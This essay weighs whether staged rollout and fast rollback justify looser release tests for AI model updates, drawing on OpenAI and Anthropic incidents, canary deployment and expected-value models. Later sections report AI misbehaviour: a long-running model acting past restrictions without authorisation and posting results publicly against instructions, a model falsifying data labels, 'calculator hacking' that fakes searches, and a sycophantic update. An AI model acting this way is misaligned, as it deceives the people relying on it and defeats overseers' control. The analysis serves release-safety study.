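# Fast rollback and staged rollout as reasons for looser release tests on AI model updates

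## What release tests, staged rollout and rollback are

Companies that run AI chatbots change the models behind them many times a year. A model update replaces the model people already use with a changed version, often under the same product name. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it within a year (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). By then about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), so even a slight change in the model's manner reached many people.

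Before an AI model update reaches users, it must pass a test or review called the pre-launch gate. The developer can then release it to a small share of users first and widen access in steps, which is called staged rollout. If the update turns out to be bad, the developer can switch users back to an earlier version, which is called rollback. A company that hosts its own model can usually complete a rollback within days. Some people conclude that an update needs a less demanding gate if it reaches users gradually, under monitoring, with the old version ready to be restored. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how staged rollout and rollback work.

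### How a company makes an update

An update usually builds on an existing model. OpenAI starts from a pre-trained base model, a network that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing, and trains it further. It first fine-tunes the network on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them with a set of reward signals, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

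The relative weights of the signals affect the result as much as the choice of signals does. Suppose one signal has 6 of 10 units of weight. If engineers add a new signal with 5 units, the old one's share drops from 60% to 40%, even though its own weight hasn't changed. It then does less to limit any behaviour it was restraining. OpenAI suspects that something like this happened with its April 2025 update, which the company withdrew because it flattered users so heavily.

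OpenAI's engineers often test many minor adjustments separately, then merge them into a single updated model and evaluate that model for launch. Separate tests cannot find a fault that appears only when two adjustments are combined, and ten adjustments make 45 pairs. Any such faults have to be found in the evaluation of the merged model, which covers only what someone thought to measure.

Changes outside the network can do the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. To make its coding tool, Claude Code, less wordy, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. The line capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, but in combination with other prompt changes, the line hurt coding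 quality. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line four days after shipping it.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measured how common such side effects are for developers who build products on top of a model. It compared three versions of GPT-4o with each other, and three versions of Meta's Llama 3, and checked for each prompt how often the output met particular requirements. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but in 22.9% of cases the newer version did worse. Large drops were almost twice as likely for requirements that the prompt left unstated as for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that a reader could skim, a change that OpenAI probably did not intend.

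An update can also score higher overall and still fail on individual questions that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this a negative flip and gives examples from multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. A rising average is weak evidence that no particular user is worse off. The people affected may not know that anything has changed, because providers alter weights, safety policies and serving systems behind an unchanged address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out. That paper cites an earlier finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The drop may not mean that the code itself got worse, since a change in the formatting around it is enough to stop it from running directly. But either kind of change would cause failures for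 a company whose software fed the output straight into another program.

### The four checks before launch

In May 2025 OpenAI set out the checks that an update to ChatGPT went through, in more detail than companies usually give.

OpenAI ran offline evaluations first. These are fixed sets of questions that test mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness without involving users. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model.

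Next, experienced model designers talked to the candidate model in sessions known inside the company as "vibe checks". These were meant to catch what automated scores miss, and they openly relied on judgement and taste.

Safety evaluations then tested mostly for direct harm a malicious user could do with the model, but also covered its answers in high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI added tests for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses.

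The last check was a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

Only the safety evaluations could formally stop a release. A launch-blocking fault is one that stops a release until the developer fixes it, whatever the other results, and in early 2025 this status applied mainly to misuse and the high-stakes topics. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. Managers decided whether to launch by weighing offline scores, expert impressions and A/B results. A poor A/B result could presumably have stopped an update, but no rule required that, and experts had no formal veto. In April 2025 some of the expert testers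 felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because the offline scores and A/B results were good. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it the biggest mistake of the episode that OpenAI had put automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' judgement.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a rough proxy or a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases. By June 2026 it had added deployment simulation, which replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often the model will misbehave (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

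The A/B test in this list is both the last of the release tests and the first stage of the rollout. OpenAI counts it among the checks before deployment, but real people are already using the new model while it runs. A company that proposes to "test less and stage more" may therefore partly be relabeling the same experiment.

### Moving users from one version to another

Software engineers developed staged rollout long before chatbots. Hilton (2017) wrote in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's reliability engineers had come to assume that every new release may contain bugs, some of which appear only in production. The usual safeguard is a canary, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation. A load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers, sends a few percent of traffic to the new version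 and the rest to the old one. Engineers compare the two versions and, if they find no problems with the new one, raise its share of traffic.

In a worked example from Google, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to only 5% of traffic limits errors to 1% of all requests (0.20 × 0.05), compared with 20% in a full release. The lower rate also hides the fault from anyone who watches only the total, so the monitoring has to count errors separately for each version.

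AWS's *Continuous deployment* describes one variant, shadow deployment, in which both models receive the traffic but only the old one's answers reach users. In another variant, blue/green deployment, the company keeps two complete environments running, one serving users and one on standby, and moves traffic to the standby when it is ready.

Chatbots make it harder to compare a canary with the old version. Google warns that a canary's response to one request can change what the client sends next, and that the next request may go to the old version. In a chat, each reply becomes part of later requests, because the model reads the whole conversation before responding, including any replies another version wrote. One way to keep the groups separate is to hold each user to one version. Some routing does this in effect by keeping follow-up messages on the same server, but a user sent to a faulty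 server then keeps returning to it. This happened to some Claude users in August 2025, when a routing error sent their requests to wrongly configured servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

### What a rollback needs, and why it takes a day

To roll back an update, a company needs the old version's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network) and enough servers with those weights loaded to carry the traffic. Storing weights is cheap, and Anthropic has promised to keep those of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. But Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes the cost and complexity of keeping models in service as roughly proportional to the number served. A company may therefore have an old version in storage but be unable to serve it right away.

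With a full blue/green arrangement, rollback is a change to the router and takes effect almost at once. The arrangement needs twice the hardware for as long as the old environment stays up, which is hard to provide for a large language model that runs on scarce chips. A company that has already given the old version's servers to the new one must load the old weights again before it can roll back.

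*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 took much longer, around 24 hours. That was about as long as the rollout, which began on a Thursday and finished the next day. The only reason OpenAI gives is that it wanted to manage stability and avoid introducing new issues.

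The rest is a simple inference. A server can't serve users while it is loading a model, so the other servers must carry its users, and the company can convert only a small part of the fleet at a time. If it converts a fiftieth at a time, and each batch takes five minutes to load and twenty to check, the whole fleet is back on the old version after about 21 hours. A rollback is therefore itself a deployment, and a careful company stages it. OpenAI staged its rollback of a GPT-4o update. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that free users were fully back on the old version while paying users were still waiting.

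Distribution through other companies' clouds can make this take even longer. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware and through Amazon's and Google's platforms as well as its own. It deployed a fix for the August routing error on 4 September 2025, but the fix didn't reach the last platform until 18 September. The fix corrected a routing rule and did not roll back a model, so the two weeks are not directly comparable with OpenAI's day, but they do show that a fix can reach some platforms long before it reaches all of them.

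Companies can take quicker, cruder measures before a rollback. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the Sunday night before its rollback began, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. AWS lists two alternatives to rollback. A fallback replaces the model with a simple rule of thumb, and a roll-through moves on to the next version. Under an Australian government standard for public agencies, *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, systems should revert automatically when a predefined critical failure occurs, and people should decide how to handle other failures.

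Even a fast rollback only sends traffic back to the old version. arc42's *Canary deployment* notes that correctness also depends on what the new version wrote into shared data while it was live. For a chatbot, that data would include saved conversations and stored memories about the user, which the old model would keep reading.

### Released weights

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. These developers have no router to change. They can publish a corrected version, but they cannot make anyone install it or delete copies of the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread of such models as quick and irreversible, and adds that nobody can monitor their use centrally, so the developer may not learn of a fault.

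OpenAI made its release test stricter in August 2025 because it could not roll back the models it was about to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that if attackers retrained the models for harm after release, the company could neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Before publishing, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cyber operations. It released the models after its safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for high capability. This case doesn't show that being able to roll back a model justifies a looser test.

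### The question, and three regimes

The possibility of reverting can enter the decision in two ways. It can add protection after launch and leave the gate where it was, or it can serve as a reason to lower the gate. Only the second is in dispute. It helps to keep three regimes apart:

- **Strict gate, full launch.** The update must pass demanding tests and then goes to everyone at once. Published weights come close to this by necessity.
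- **Strict gate, staged launch.** The tests stay as demanding and the rollout is gradual as well. After its troubles of spring 2026 Anthropic promised this for any change that might cost its coding tool intelligence: a broader set of evaluations, a waiting period and a gradual rollout. Google likewise expects testing to give reasonable confidence in a release before the canary starts.
- **Looser gate, staged launch.** The update faces fewer or easier tests because the stages, the monitoring and the rollback should limit the damage from whatever slips through.

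Much depends on which regimes one compares. Take exposure, the number of users who have the update multiplied by the days they have it, and some invented numbers. A strict gate lets a faulty update through 2% of the time and a looser one 6%. The company needs three days to notice and withdraw a fault. A full launch reaches 100 million users and a first stage reaches 1 million. The expected exposure to a fault, per update, is then:

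| Regime | Calculation | Expected user-days |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate, full launch | 0.02 × 300 million | 6 million |
| Strict gate, staged launch | 0.02 × 3 million | 60,000 |
| Looser gate, staged launch | 0.06 × 3 million | 180,000 |

The looser gate with stages has about a thirty-third of the exposure of a full launch, but three times that of the same stages behind a strict gate. The whole improvement comes from the stages, which the company could use without loosening the gate. So the case for the looser gate has to rest on the money saved by skipping tests or on releasing a better model sooner. Anyone making that case also has to defend the assumption, used in every row of the table, that three days are enough to notice the fault, whether 1 million or 100 million people have the update.

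## The case for a looser bar when an update can be reverted

The argument for a looser gate has four premises:

1. Tests before launch miss some faults that real use reveals.
2. Delay withholds the update's benefits from users, and those benefits can include safety fixes.
3. While few people have the update, a fault can harm only a few.
4. Switching back to the old version ends the harm.

If all four are true, a company that tests for another two weeks gives up two weeks of benefit to catch faults that the first stage of its rollout would have caught with little harm. Software engineers reason this way about websites, and some of their conditions for the argument matter here too.

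### Where the argument comes from

New releases and configuration changes trigger most incidents at Google. Its engineers still favor frequent releases, because they get bug fixes and security patches to users sooner. Each release also contains fewer changes, which makes it easier to roll back. Since a test environment never quite matches production, the engineers rely on a canary, a trial release to a small part of production, to catch the remaining defects.

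*Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes how a staged rollout can replace a capacity test. A company can send a new version more and more real traffic, with a rollback ready, to find out how much load it can bear, and so avoid building a separate test environment. This is one of the most favourable cases for a looser bar, because overload usually shows up quickly on a graph and a slow page rarely does anyone lasting harm.

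Google's engineers also set a limit on how much failure they will accept, called an error budget. Alvidrez (2015), in conference slides from Google, defined it as the headroom between a service's performance and the threshold it has to meet. If 99.9% of requests must succeed, one in a thousand may fail. A release that fails 20% of its requests would then use up a month's budget in 3.6 hours if it received all the traffic, but would take three days if it received 5%. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why the company tolerates any failure. Beyond a certain point, more reliability means fewer new features and much higher costs, and users hardly notice the gain because their phone or mobile network fails more often than the service does.

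An error budget can also slow releases. When a team exceeds its budget, Google Cloud (2018) advises it to move developers from new features to the causes of the failures, for instance by building a better test set, and to expect fewer or smaller releases for a while. A company that loosens its release tests on this basis should therefore be ready to tighten them after a run of bad updates. It also needs a way to count failures that the server doesn't detect. A server automatically logs a failed request, but when a chatbot flatters a user or gives bad medical advice, the server logs the request as successful.

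Outside engineering, the best-known version of the argument comes from Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. In a letter to shareholders covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), he called consequential, nearly irreversible decisions "one-way doors". In the next year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he wrote that many decisions are reversible "two-way doors" and can be made with a light-weight process. He thought most decisions should be made with about 70% of the information one would like to have, because waiting for 90% is usually too slow. But he added that a company then has to be good at quickly recognising and correcting bad decisions.

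A later Amazon shareholder letter defines a two-way door more exactly, as a decision that can be reversed and has few or no ramifications if it proves wrong. Rollback guarantees only the first condition, because the ramifications of a bad update depend on what the model did to people while it was live.

### The inequality behind it

The premises fit into a single comparison of expected values. A company should release under the looser bar if

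**b × w > Δp × (h × E + c)**

where:

- **b** is the benefit that the update brings per day;
- **w** is the number of days that the stricter test adds before release;
- **Δp** is the added chance that a fault ships, meaning the chance under the looser test minus the chance under the stricter one;
- **h** is the harm that a fault does per exposed user-day;
- **E** is the exposure, in user-days, before the company reverses the update;
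- **c** is the cost of reverting, both to the company and to users who have to change versions again.

The left side is what people lose by waiting. A stricter test delays every stage of the rollout, so if the next update will replace this one on a fixed date, the full audience loses *w* days of benefit, however small the first stage is. That benefit may be a reduction in harm. If the current version sometimes gives dangerous advice and the update gives less of it, every day of extra testing leaves users with the more dangerous model. The formula leaves out the cost of running the test, which one can add to the left side if it is large.

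The right side is the expected cost of the faults that the stricter test would have stopped. Both options use the same stages, so a fault that gets past both tests reaches users either way and has no effect on Δp. Surprises in live use are therefore a good reason to release in stages, but a weaker reason to loosen the tests. Someone who wants to drop a test has to show that it rarely catches anything the remaining ones would miss.

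To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, take the 2% and 6% failure rates used earlier, so that Δp is 0.04. Suppose 100 million people use the product and the update is worth a tenth of a cent a day to each of them. Then *b* is 100,000 dollars a day, and ten days of extra testing cost 1 million dollars in lost benefit. Suppose also that a fault does one dollar of harm a day to each exposed user, and that a rollback costs 2 million dollars.

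| Who has the update before the company reverses it | Exposure (user-days) | Expected cost of the looser bar (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people for 3 days | 3 million | 200,000 |
| 1 million for 7 days, then 10 million for 3 days | 37 million | 1.56 million |
| 100 million for 3 days | 300 million | 12.1 million |

The looser bar wins easily in the top row and loses in the other two. The break-even point is 23 million user-days, which a product with 100 million users reaches less than six hours after a full release. At the exposure in the top row, the looser bar also loses if the harm averages more than about $7.70 per user-day instead of $1. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad the fault is and how long it will take to notice, neither of which the company knows on launch day.

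Each of the three main counterpoints to the argument attacks a particular premise:

- **Some harm outlasts the rollback.** This attacks the premise that reverting ends the harm. If a user's loss continues after the switch back, *h* has to include the whole of it, and a short exposure may no longer be cheap.
- **Some faults come to light late.** This attacks the premise that small exposure limits harm. Exposure stays small only if the company notices the fault before it widens the rollout, as the middle row of the table shows.
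- **Users grow attached to a version.** This also attacks the premise that reverting ends the harm, because taking a version away can hurt the people who have come to rely on it. It raises *c*.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, gives a theoretical example of harm that persists after its cause is removed. In his model, people who rely on AI gradually lose the skill to do the task themselves. A temporary rise in AI's benefit, for example from a period of low prices, can leave a population dependent on AI after the benefit has fallen back. The model concerns AI adoption in general and has no data on updates.

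Anyone using the formula also assumes that harm and benefit can be traded against each other. An average harm of one dollar per user-day over 3 million user-days gives the same result whether it is a slight nuisance to everyone or a 3-million-dollar injury to one person. A company that calls a fault launch-blocking refuses to weigh that kind of fault against benefits, so the inequality is useful only for faults the company is willing to weigh.

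The estimate of *h* also needs to include harm to people outside the company. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that firms adopt a risky technology inefficiently when they don't bear all of the social damage. A company that counts only its own refunds and bad press will underestimate *h*.

### Reversibility in an economic model

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) contains the published model most similar to the inequality. It models how fast a society should adopt AI while its harms are uncertain. There are two periods, and adoption brings a benefit B per unit in each. If AI is harmful, it also does damage D, which is larger than B. A planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful and chooses a level of adoption between 0 and 1 for the first period. If AI is harmful, the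 chance of finding out by the end of that period equals the level of adoption, so wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption is then worth

(B − μD) + δ(1 − μ)B

where δ is the weight on the second period. The left-hand bracket is the expected result of the first period. The rest is the benefit in the second period if AI proves harmless, and it contains no damage, because a planner who has discovered harm stops. The sum is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)B / (D + δB). (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in that denominator, which doesn't follow from its own expression.)

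With B = 1, D = 3 and δ = 0.9, being able to reverse adoption more than doubles the highest chance of harm at which the planner should adopt fully, from 21% to 49%. The limit is lower when adoption is irreversible because a planner who discovers harm has to keep suffering it. For a planner who could learn nothing from use, the limit would be 33%.

That supports the looser bar, but it depends on how the planner learns. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests can reveal harm without anyone adopting the technology. If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives the planner no extra reason to hurry. The planner adopts at once if the benefit exceeds the expected damage and otherwise waits for the lab results. AI companies learn both from lab tests and from use, so Gans's model supports early release only as a way to find faults that lab tests can't.

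The premises are also in some tension, because exposing few people makes a small stage safe but can make it uninformative. In the model, releasing AI to 1% of the population gives only a 1% chance of discovering harm. That figure is too pessimistic for a common fault, which a million users will run into very quickly, but it is closer to the truth for a rare one.

Other economists also recommend gradual adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that learns about the risks over time, and find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up, much as in a staged rollout. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments over a pause because AI's consequences will probably be hard to reverse. So people can favour small first steps whether or not they think rollback works.

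### Iterative deployment and the dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's general policy of what it calls iterative deployment is based on the idea that use reveals things tests cannot. It releases systems early and often, and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards. It opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. Misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, and its evaluations had limitations.

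The fullest statement of the policy is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden jump. If so, developers could prepare only by treating the weaker systems that came before it with great caution. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But if a model's risks become unacceptable, OpenAI may test it in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs.

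OpenAI's 2025 statement caused a dispute because it gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as its example of "outsized caution" from the days when the company expected a sudden jump. OpenAI had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse and given a few news outlets access to a demo. It later published a partial version, and the full model some months after that. Many researchers thought at the time that the fears were overblown, or even a publicity stunt.

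Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, took part in the decisions about GPT-2 and objected to this account. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports his reply that OpenAI was already practicing iterative deployment when it released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, and that none of this depended on AGI arriving suddenly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that the fears look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of iterative deployment is to find out whether a model is harmless while you can still turn it off.

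Brundage seems to be right about the history, but GPT-2 is an awkward precedent for a looser bar. OpenAI staged the release but had no rollback, since it could not recall weights it had published. This made OpenAI more cautious, because its only protection was to wait before publishing more.

Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. He thought the statement treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and implied that without it the company should "just keep shipping". This is partly a judgement about tone, and OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, even if nobody has yet seen the harm in the real world. But a company that uses the inequality can shift the burden without intending to. It can estimate *b* from usage data and read *w* off a calendar, but it has to guess Δp and *h* for any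 fault it hasn't met before. If it leaves out harms it can't measure, it in effect sets them to zero, and the inequality will always favour the looser bar. To avoid this, the company would have to write down at least a very rough estimate of those harms before launch.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always fit that description. OpenAI's reasoning depends on the same condition, since a company can learn about the next system from the current one only to the extent that the two are alike. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Trager's point therefore counts mainly against using the policy for new generations of models, and is closer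 to an argument for using it for routine updates.

It is hard to know in advance which updates are minor. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers evaluate any update that could increase risk before launching it, and put large updates through the whole process for a new model. It suggests measuring the size of an update by the amount of additional training or the gain on important benchmarks. Neither measure would have flagged the one-line prompt change that involved no training and made Claude Code worse at coding.

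A looser bar for minor updates than for launches also gives people a reason to call their changes minor. Google's engineers saw this with ordinary software when operations teams introduced launch reviews, and developers soon had fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates". The example can be taken as a point against strict gates too, since people find ways around them.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, objected to exposing the public at all. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may release harmful capabilities before the developer has dealt with them, and he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry could get away with. That comparison is too broad, because web companies routinely test new software on their users, though drugs and buildings must pass checks first.

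His worry about exposure is harder to answer. A staged rollout always exposes somebody, and Shevlane and colleagues warn that even a restricted deployment could pose extreme risk if the model is capable enough and poorly aligned, meaning that it doesn't reliably behave as its developers intend. OpenAI can reply that some threats only become visible in real use. That explains why some people have to get the update first, but not why the company should pick them at random and perhaps not tell them. In the worked example, 100 million people share the benefit of releasing early while 1 million bear the risk. Starting with volunteers or the company's own staff would answer at least part of the objection.

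### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI's best example of iterative deployment to date started with its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group inside the company and monitored what it did. The model sometimes kept pursuing its goal after it met a restriction, and took actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

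OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It found that models were worse at remembering their instructions over long runs, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable when the sequence is not. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

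This is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss, and that a company can act on what it learns. It also supports Trager's point, because OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods, and those tests missed problems in a model that can work for days. The evidence that the fix worked is weaker, since OpenAI judged the results itself and replaying a task doesn't always lead the model to misbehave again.

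But in the terms used earlier, the episode is closest to a strict gate with a staged launch and one extra stage inside the company, rather than a looser gate. Everyone who used the model worked for OpenAI, so the failures appeared before any public release. OpenAI responded by making its tests more demanding, and it still calls evaluation before deployment essential.

One incident also counts against the premise that reverting ends the harm. OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark, in which participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat. The model found a better training method and posted it to the benchmark's public code repository instead, as the benchmark's instructions asked participants to do. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several participants had already seen it and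 used the method in their own entries. Six successive world records cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set one of them, having found the post while another company was testing it on the same benchmark.

The leak seems to have done no harm, since it only revealed a training method. If the post had contained a customer's private data, OpenAI could have withdrawn it just as quickly but could not have removed the copies. The inequality would also have been a poor measure of the damage, because it measures exposure in user-days, and here a single, briefly public post was enough to cause the leak.

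## What tests can find before any user is exposed

OpenAI's tests missed the long-running model's misbehaviour, which was found only when the model was used inside the company. The case for looser release tests is strongest for faults like that, because a test that can't find a fault only delays the release. Tests can miss a fault because the developer runs too few of them to catch something rare, because the prompts differ from what people write, or because the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would with a user. Researchers made progress on all three problems in 2025 and 2026, so the argument for looser tests is now weaker.

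### How much a clean test rules out

A developer who runs a thousand test conversations without finding a fault hasn't shown that the fault never occurs. Suppose it occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent conversations all turn out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

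**p ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, one can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the same figure from the other direction: in 100,000 conversations, a fault with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. For a chatbot that writes a billion replies a day, that still leaves room for a lot of failures:

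| Clean test replies | Highest plausible rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

The rule assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found rare failures of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have shown no falsification 84% of the time. Apollo ran an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only 100 times, which was enough because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. In another 20,000 runs, with a prompt that described the harm false labels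 would do, Astra falsified none. By the rule of three, its rate under those conditions is probably below 0.015%.

Asking each question only once also misses failures, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When they took a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B, built from its most likely words, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

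### Replaying ordinary conversations

Many safety tests are hard on purpose. OpenAI builds one set, Challenging Prompts, from real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts are good at finding weaknesses, but a model's failure rate on them can be a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such failures in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Both sets of figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It is OpenAI's main study of deployment simulation, which replays ordinary conversations instead of using deliberately hard prompts.

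The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and drops the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the instructions for an AI grader, and has the grader count how often each kind occurs. The resulting rates are the forecast, which can inform the decision to release.
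5. After release, the same grader counts the same things in real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecast.

The last step is unusual for a release test, because it lets the developer find out how far the test was wrong.

The study covered four versions of GPT-5 and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. Sycophancy, the fault behind the withdrawn update of April 2025, was not on the list. OpenAI used only chats from people who let it train on their data, and excluded business customers, outside developers and any conversation with an attached file. The results may not hold for the conversations it left out.

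### How good the forecasts were

The most basic thing to know before a launch is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both kinds of test could be compared. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts, the older test, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where the old and new models both passed every prompt, so the test gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation still looks better, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, but that is very few cases.

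The simulation would also have caught the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in this ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and treats it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The audit detected the behaviour when OpenAI later ran it on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. This is encouraging, but it was a single, fairly common behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

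The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared them with the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but had no advantage overall (p = 0.66). These are some of its best and worst results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Found after release |
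|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation almost exactly predicted the threefold rise in false claims about tools. But it predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. It also predicted slightly less emotional reliance, when in fact there was two and a half times as much.

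Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in categories where rates changed more. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. But a developer deciding whether to launch can't tell which categories will change that much.

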